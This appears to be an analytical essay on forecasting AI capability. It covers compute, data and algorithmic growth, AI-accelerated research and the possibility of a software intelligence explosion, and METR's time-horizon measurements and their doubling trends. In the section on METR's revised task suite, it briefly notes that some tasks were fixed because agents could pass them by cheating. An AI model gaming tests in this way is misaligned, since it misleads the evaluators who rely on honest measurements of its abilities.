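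The price of a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025 this took o4-mini about 43 million tokens, and in December it took GPT-5.2 about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that prices generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a thousandfold increase in test-time compute in three to four years. Ord assumes that efficiency gains offset about a threefold increase each year, so a thousandfold increase would take about six years. Epoch AI warns that its trend may be too optimistic, since small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than in general use.

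Ord was right that RL could not keep growing cheaply, which follows from arithmetic. The factor of 10,000 describes OpenAI's first reasoning models on one kind of problem, and the million-fold figure is that factor multiplied by an even rougher conversion, so neither is reliable enough to use as a constant in a forecast.

### Forecasting from training compute alone

A forecaster who knows only how much compute two models were trained with can misjudge which one predicts text better. Llama 3 8B was trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Chinchilla with 5.9 × 10²³, but the corrected formula gives Llama 3 8B the higher loss, 2.02 compared with 1.97. Meta used the extra training compute to get a model that needs less compute to run.

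As RL grows, forecasts based on total training compute can go from too low to too high. While RL rises from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%, the total only doubles, so these forecasts miss most of a hundredfold increase in RL. The next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by 50. If that increase brings only the same capability gain as the first, a forecaster who fitted a trend to the earlier period will expect far too much.

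Total training compute doesn't include test-time compute. A forecast of what a model can do has to include a token budget per task, because a larger budget can make the same model's time horizon several times longer. If token prices keep falling, ability at a fixed price can rise even in a year when the largest training run doesn't grow.

Pretraining, RL and inference compete for the same chips, and Ord notes that the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. A company's total computing capacity is therefore a better starting point for a forecast than its largest training run, but the forecaster must also predict how the company will divide that capacity.

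## Whether compute, data and algorithms can keep growing

A scaling law relates loss to compute, not to the calendar, so a forecast for a particular year also needs a growth rate for compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss along the best split of model size and data is proportional to C^(−0.178). Suppose two developers start with the same budget, and one multiplies its training compute by 5 every year while the other multiplies it by 2.5:

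| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, growing 5× a year | 1× | 5× | 25× | 125× | 625× |
| Reducible loss remaining | 100% | 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| Compute, growing 2.5× a year | 1× | 2.5× | 6.3× | 16× | 39× |
| Reducible loss remaining | 100% | 85% | 72% | 61% | 52% |

The first developer halves its reducible loss in 2.4 years and the second in 4.2.

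According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers use a growing share of that supply or run their chips for longer.

### The growth of training runs

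Epoch AI reports a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the fivefold figure. Spending on training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2-fold a year, which roughly matches the fivefold figure.

The recent trend is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. A run of that size may exist, but according to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fortieth of that compute.

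Longer runs have supplied part of the growth. Epoch AI finds that training time has increased by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, but that extending runs beyond about nine months will probably not help, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold for the same price, a combined factor of 4.05. For a run that lasts T years and must end on a fixed date, useful compute is then proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is highest at T = 1/ln 4.05, or 8.6 months.

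On current trends, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stopped getting longer, growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference by adding chips faster.

### Chips, money and power

Sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT sharply increased demand for Nvidia's H100. Growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may last only until Nvidia's next generation of chips arrives.

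The leading companies can grow faster than this for a while because they still use a minority of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing at a similar rate and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

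Epoch AI considers a simple case in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples each year. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of the world's compute in less than three and a half years.

After that, the companies could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its annual capital spending every year, and that spending may already be $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and chips keep improving.

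Money is unlikely to be the first limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends more on borrowing. Lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

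About $34.5 billion of that pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Broadcom, which profits from selling the systems, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with partial guarantees from Google. These deals are good evidence that a fast-growing AI company can borrow tens of billions of dollars, but much weaker evidence that a trillion-dollar industry could borrow enough to double every year, because the guarantors would have to grow too.

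Sites with enough electricity are scarce. A developer needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment, which is one reason Anthropic's five data centres are spread across several builders and power markets. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 should mostly be visible already.

Those plans suggest some slowing. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. If the doubling continued from November 2026, the largest site would have the capacity of about 6 million H100s by January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million. A larger site could still appear, and developers can split a training run between sites.

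Serving users takes chips that could otherwise be used for training, but chips now serve users more efficiently. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even so, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### The stock of human text

Training with more compute also requires more data. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for differences in quality and for some repetition. They expected developers to use up this text between 2026 and 2032.

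The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a similar date for running out of text. Under that formula, a training run of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 80 times Grok 4's training compute, would need 300 trillion tokens. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run would reach that size in early 2028. Developers who train smaller models on more text, as Meta did with Llama 3, would run out sooner.

Repeating text delays the problem. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

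D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first reading, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each repetition is worth a little less than the one before:

| Times the model reads the text | 1 | 4 | 16 | 40 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent amount of new text | 1× | 3.7× | 10.5× | 14.9× | 16× |

Up to four readings are therefore almost as good as new text, and after about 40 a further reading is worth almost nothing.

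Newer work suggests that this ceiling depends partly on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used about 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, and they averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The best combination was equivalent to having 5.2 times as much data. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the size of the gain for frontier models is uncertain.

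Developers can also have models write training text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the output of the last. The models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data and then broke down, which is called model collapse. Developers can keep the human text, though, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic text was added to the original data instead of replacing it.

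Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic training data on over 1,000 models in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Training only on web pages that a model had rephrased was no faster than training on the originals. Models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Training only on textbook-style text written by a model gave worse results.

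Synthetic text therefore seems to extend the supply of human text rather than replace it, at least in pretraining. In RL, by contrast, the model writes its own attempts, and the scarce input is suitable tasks with reliable checkers. Data quality matters too. In Patel and Han's experiments, better datasets saved more compute between 2019 and 2025 than better model recipes did. A shortage of text would make pretraining less efficient, but these results give little reason to expect pretraining to stop improving when web text runs out.

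### How much better algorithms contribute

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute because nobody can count it directly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated it by combining capability scores with estimates of training compute. Their method separates the gain in score that comes with more compute from the gain over time at equal compute. As an example with invented point values, suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and by 7.8 points a year when compute stays the same. A year of better methods then raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(7.8/10), or about six. Their actual estimate is also sixfold a year. Epoch AI's analysis of training times used threefold, with an interval of 2 to 6.

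Researchers often multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year, and a score that rises with the logarithm of effective compute would improve about a quarter more slowly. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, the same drop in compute growth would slow the score's improvement by a fifth.

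That calculation treats the two inputs as independent, but they may not be. Algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations by removing them one at a time from small models. Together they accounted for less than a factor of 10 of that gain, and other published innovations added less than another factor of 10.

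Most of the unexplained gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes tokens in sequence, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute than an LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. With this effect included, a gain of 6,930 times could be explained at frontier scale. Progress was far slower for small models.

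This follows from the power laws. Suppose the old method's reducible loss at compute C is A₁ × C^(−γ₁) and the new method's is A₂ × C^(−γ₂). To match the new method at compute C, the old method needs (A₁/A₂)^(1/γ₁) × C^(γ₂/γ₁) compute. Dividing by C gives the efficiency gain, which is proportional to C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1). The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but it grows without limit if γ₂ is even slightly larger than γ₁.

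Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. In the example, the design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. An exponent only 11% larger would produce that difference.

Scale dependence matters because some of the apparent gain from better algorithms comes from more compute. Davidson gives the example of a company that trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the company will report an algorithmic gain of about 3.3 times. But if it had trained a model with the new methods on only the 2025 budget, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model,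 a gain of 2.5 times. The second figure is the relevant one if compute stops growing.

Davidson considers the correction small, guessing that companies measure their progress every few months, so compute grows little between measurements. The correction would be much larger for estimates that span a decade, such as the figure of 22,000. A slowdown in compute would therefore probably reduce efficiency gains too, and the quarter calculated above is on the low side.

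### Whether fast growth in RL was a one-off

Some forecasters argued that progress would slow once RL made up a large share of training compute, because RL compute could then no longer grow faster than the total budget. Suppose RL starts at 1% of a training budget that grows fivefold a year, and RL compute grows 25-fold a year. RL's share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two, but it can't rise fivefold again. Once the share reaches its maximum, RL compute can grow only fivefold a year, the same rate as the budget. If scores rise with the logarithm of RL compute, this halves the yearly gain from RL.

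The argument became popular because capability improved faster as RL grew. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year. Since the first reasoning models were released, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

The timing matches only approximately. The break came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and the scores around it are imprecise (GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval from 115 to 133). The best score had also barely risen between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.6 in February 2024, so some of the later growth looks fast because it followed a slow period. RL is still the most likely main cause, since o1 and o3 gained so much with almost no change in pretraining loss.

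Grok 4's RL compute had apparently caught up with its pretraining compute by mid-2025, so if RL's catch-up had been the only cause of the faster progress, progress should have slowed by 2026. The index shows no slowdown. Gemini 3 Pro held the record at 154 in November 2025, and a trend of 14 points a year would have raised the record to about 168 a year later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is above the trend for reasoning models that came before GPT-6 Astra.

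This counts against the forecast more than against the argument. The arithmetic of shares can't be wrong, and returns to RL may well have fallen in 2026. But the forecast depended on nothing else speeding up, and pretraining loss began to fall faster that year as well.

### AI systems that speed up research

AI systems can also speed up progress by helping to develop their successors. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That period includes most of the reasoning-model era, so the doubling is relative to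 a pace that RL had already increased.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3. The published calculation uses Anthropic's AECI scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

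Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Including recent unreleased models also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

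*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. The public evidence supports the acceleration reasonably well, but the explanation for it rests mainly on METR's judgement.

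A speed-up of this kind would make capability rise faster per year even if compute grew at the old rate, because the same training run would produce a better model with better methods. It would not change any scaling law in compute. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold. To double that pace on a logarithmic scale, effective compute would have to grow 15², or 225-fold, a year. With compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold. If efficiency were already growing sixfold a year, it would have to grow 180-fold.

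Those figures seem too high to take literally. Part of the gain probably comes from changes that such a simple model captures poorly, such as better RL tasks or more productive use of test-time compute. Offsetting a slowdown in chips would take a much smaller gain in efficiency. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, raising efficiency growth from threefold to sixfold would keep effective compute growing 15-fold a year.

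Whether the process could accelerate itself depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Davidson describes a common model in which r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency roughly doubles the research those chips can support. When r is above 1, that extra research more than doubles efficiency again and each round comes faster than the last, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Progress slows if r is below 1, because each round brings a smaller gain.

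Scale-dependent algorithms make estimates of r too high, because past efficiency gains came partly from growing training runs. They also make the research harder. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the problem that automated researchers with small experiment budgets might not recognise a method like the transformer, whose benefits appear only at large scale.

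METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how well their new algorithms perform on the previous year's compute, which would let outsiders estimate r.

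## Extrapolating the length of software tasks that AI can complete

Forecasters can extend the trend in METR's time horizon instead of relying on the uncertain links from compute to loss and from loss to test scores. This gives a date when AI systems might complete software tasks that take people a week or a month.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 are mostly software, machine-learning and security tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and the other seven are research-engineering problems that take about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to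 make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

The measurement has five steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. Each AI agent attempts every task several times (METR now uses six runs), and a program scores the results.
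3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t, where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. The constant α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Groups of similar tasks get less weight.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
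5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to their logarithms. The slope gives the doubling time.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Then β is about 0.6, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55. The model solves about 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A set of a thousand separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once.

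Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter and grew at a similar rate. Extending the trend gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, the trend would reach one month only 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years.

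### A larger suite and a faster trend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that agents could pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again and got these doubling times:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
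|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row uses the old measurements for models from before 2023 in both columns.)

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell to about 4.3 months because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the measured speed-up depends on which tasks it chose. Epoch AI also compared how well several kinds of curve predicted measurements left out of the fit, and found an acceleration on three measures, including the horizon.

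The table below combines METR's January figures with two later estimates. The Claude Opus 4.6 estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview estimate comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
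| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

### The 16-hour ceiling

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR can find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50% only if the model fails enough tasks, and the best models now fail few.

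One task can substantially change the estimated horizon. If METR used only five long tasks, a model that solved three instead of two would have a success rate of 60% instead of 40%. With the slope in the earlier example, its estimated horizon would be roughly 2.6 times as long. The real fit also uses shorter tasks, but they add little information about the 50% point when a model solves nearly all of them.

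The top of Mythos Preview's interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a gap of 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at the rate since 2023. The human times are also least reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the task suite as nearly saturated.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report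 that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite can measure longer tasks, but human times for the added tasks are again estimates, so that source of error remains.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Take Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours as the starting point. A month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, and log₂ 13.9 is 3.8, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times:

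| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (original trend) | 27 months | spring 2028 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023) | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 2.9 months (since 2024) | 11 months | January 2027 |

The starting point matters about as much as the rate. A one-month horizon is 5.0 doublings away if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, but only 1.3 if it was at the top. At 4.3 months per doubling, that would take 21 months or 6. Starting instead from a horizon of one 40-hour week in November 2026 leaves 2.1 doublings, which take 7 months at the recent rate and 14 at the original one.

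These dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon, reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability takes another 2.3 doublings, or 10 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

Published ranges for when AI will complete tasks of a given length can be too narrow. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends both trends to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours and calculates its ranges by resampling the models 10,000 times. It notes that these ranges leave out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, even though changing the tasks was enough to shorten the doubling time from 165 days to 131.

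### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

If any mistake is fatal and a model gets each step right with probability p, it has even odds of finishing a task of n = ln 0.5/ln p steps:

| Success rate per step | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at 50% success | 6.6 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| Steps at 80% success | 2.1 | 22 | 223 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate to a tenth, which makes the tasks AI can complete ten times as long. Under this model, the error rate must halve every seven months for the horizon to double in that time.

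Correcting mistakes has the same effect. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors in time also manages 693 steps. Kwa and colleagues credit the growth in horizons largely to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues made the per-step argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and tested it on a task that required no planning and no knowledge the model lacked. The model had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, even when smaller ones did single steps almost perfectly. But the steps weren't independent, because a model was more likely to make a mistake when its context contained its own earlier ones. Reasoning before each answer largely prevented this.

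Toby Ord proposed a version in terms of time in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, which is called a constant hazard rate. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of length T₅₀, the 50% horizon, so the chance of success is 2^(−t/T₅₀). The table compares this with METR's logistic curve for a model with a one-hour horizon:

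| Task length | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours | 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve (80% horizon of 12 minutes) | 97% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Constant hazard | 99% | 87% | 50% | 3% | almost 0% |

The measured data fit the constant-hazard model only loosely. The model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found about a fifth. METR also reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of these tasks.

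Opus 4.6's results are similarly uneven. It solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but it solved only four reliably.

Different hazard rates for different tasks would explain this pattern, because an average over easy and hard tasks changes more slowly than the result on any single task. The same effect appears with repeated attempts.

The choice between constant hazard and a logistic curve therefore matters when a forecaster uses a success rate other than 50%. For an AI model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, and the logistic curve in the table implies 3.5 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

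### A trend in time, not a law in compute

Because METR plots horizons against release dates, the slope reflects the combined effect of everything that changed between releases, including training compute, data, algorithms, reinforcement learning and the software around the model. Larger token budgets can also lengthen a horizon without any change to the model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. However, the method does not guarantee that the growth will continue.

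Pretraining scaling alone would probably produce a much slower trend. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent's error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss. With compute growing fivefold a year, that loss falls by 25% a year under the corrected Chinchilla formula, so horizons would get a third longer each year. With a doubling time of 131 days, horizons get 6.9 times longer each year.

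*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tries to connect the horizon to compute. The 2025 paper assumes that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that researchers need compute for experiments to find better algorithms. A simple version of such a model shows the argument:

- The horizon H grows with compute C and algorithmic quality Q, so that H ∝ C^u × Q^v.
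- Research improves algorithms at the rate g_Q = k × C^λ/Q^φ, where g_Q is the growth rate of Q. More compute speeds research up, and earlier progress makes further progress harder.
- If g_Q is constant, C^λ and Q^φ must grow at the same rate, so g_Q = (λ/φ) × g_C, where g_C is the growth rate of compute.
- The horizon's growth rate is then (u + vλ/φ) × g_C, which is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

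If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so slowing from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year reduces the rate by 43%. If the trend since 2023 slowed by that much, its doubling time would lengthen from 4.3 months to 7.6. Reaching a horizon of one working month, which requires 3.8 doublings, would then take 29 months instead of 16.

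A slowdown in compute could matter less than this if algorithms kept improving at their old pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of horizon growth (range 31% to 71%) and compute for the other 54%. If only the compute share slowed down, the doubling time would be 5.6 months and the horizon would take 21 months to reach one working month.

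There is little evidence for either calculation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* checks its theory by comparing compute and horizons within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This is a sensible test, since models in one family share most of their methods. But both families predate the large increases in reinforcement learning. The theory also rules out a software intelligence explosion. If one occurred, a slowdown in compute would delay long horizons by much less.

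### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of the time horizon have missed in both directions:

| Forecast | Predicted 50% horizon | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, from 50 minutes in early 2025 | 2.7 hours by February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Fast-progress scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about a working week by November |
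| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | about a working week by November |

The second row comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress. Progress did speed up, with the doubling time falling from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, but there was no very large jump.

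Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the third forecast on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised that to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still struggle with 24-hour tasks half the time after ten more months of progress.

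The choice of trend explains much of the error in Cotra's forecast. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon on the original task suite, a 165-day doubling time gives about 25 hours at the end of 2026, almost exactly Cotra's median. On the new suite, the 131-day doubling time gives about 43 hours. METR published the new figures two weeks after Cotra made the forecast.

In the March post, which the Effective Altruism Forum republished as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The reported horizon of a working week is well short of that, but the comparison is not exact because the new suite includes more open-ended tasks than the one Cotra had in mind.

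*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) said in April that agents could carry out week-long subprojects as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persisted, or by the late 2020s on the slower trend. So far, the faster date seems about right for well-specified tasks. The record of forecasts favours recent growth rates over the average since 2019, but it covers less than two years and doesn't show what happens to horizons when compute growth slows.

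### What the human times measure

The human times are noisy even for shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task, and used an expert's value for the 29% of tasks without enough valid timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

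The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length changes the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, though nobody outside METR can check this. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easy ones, and true growth would be faster than measured.

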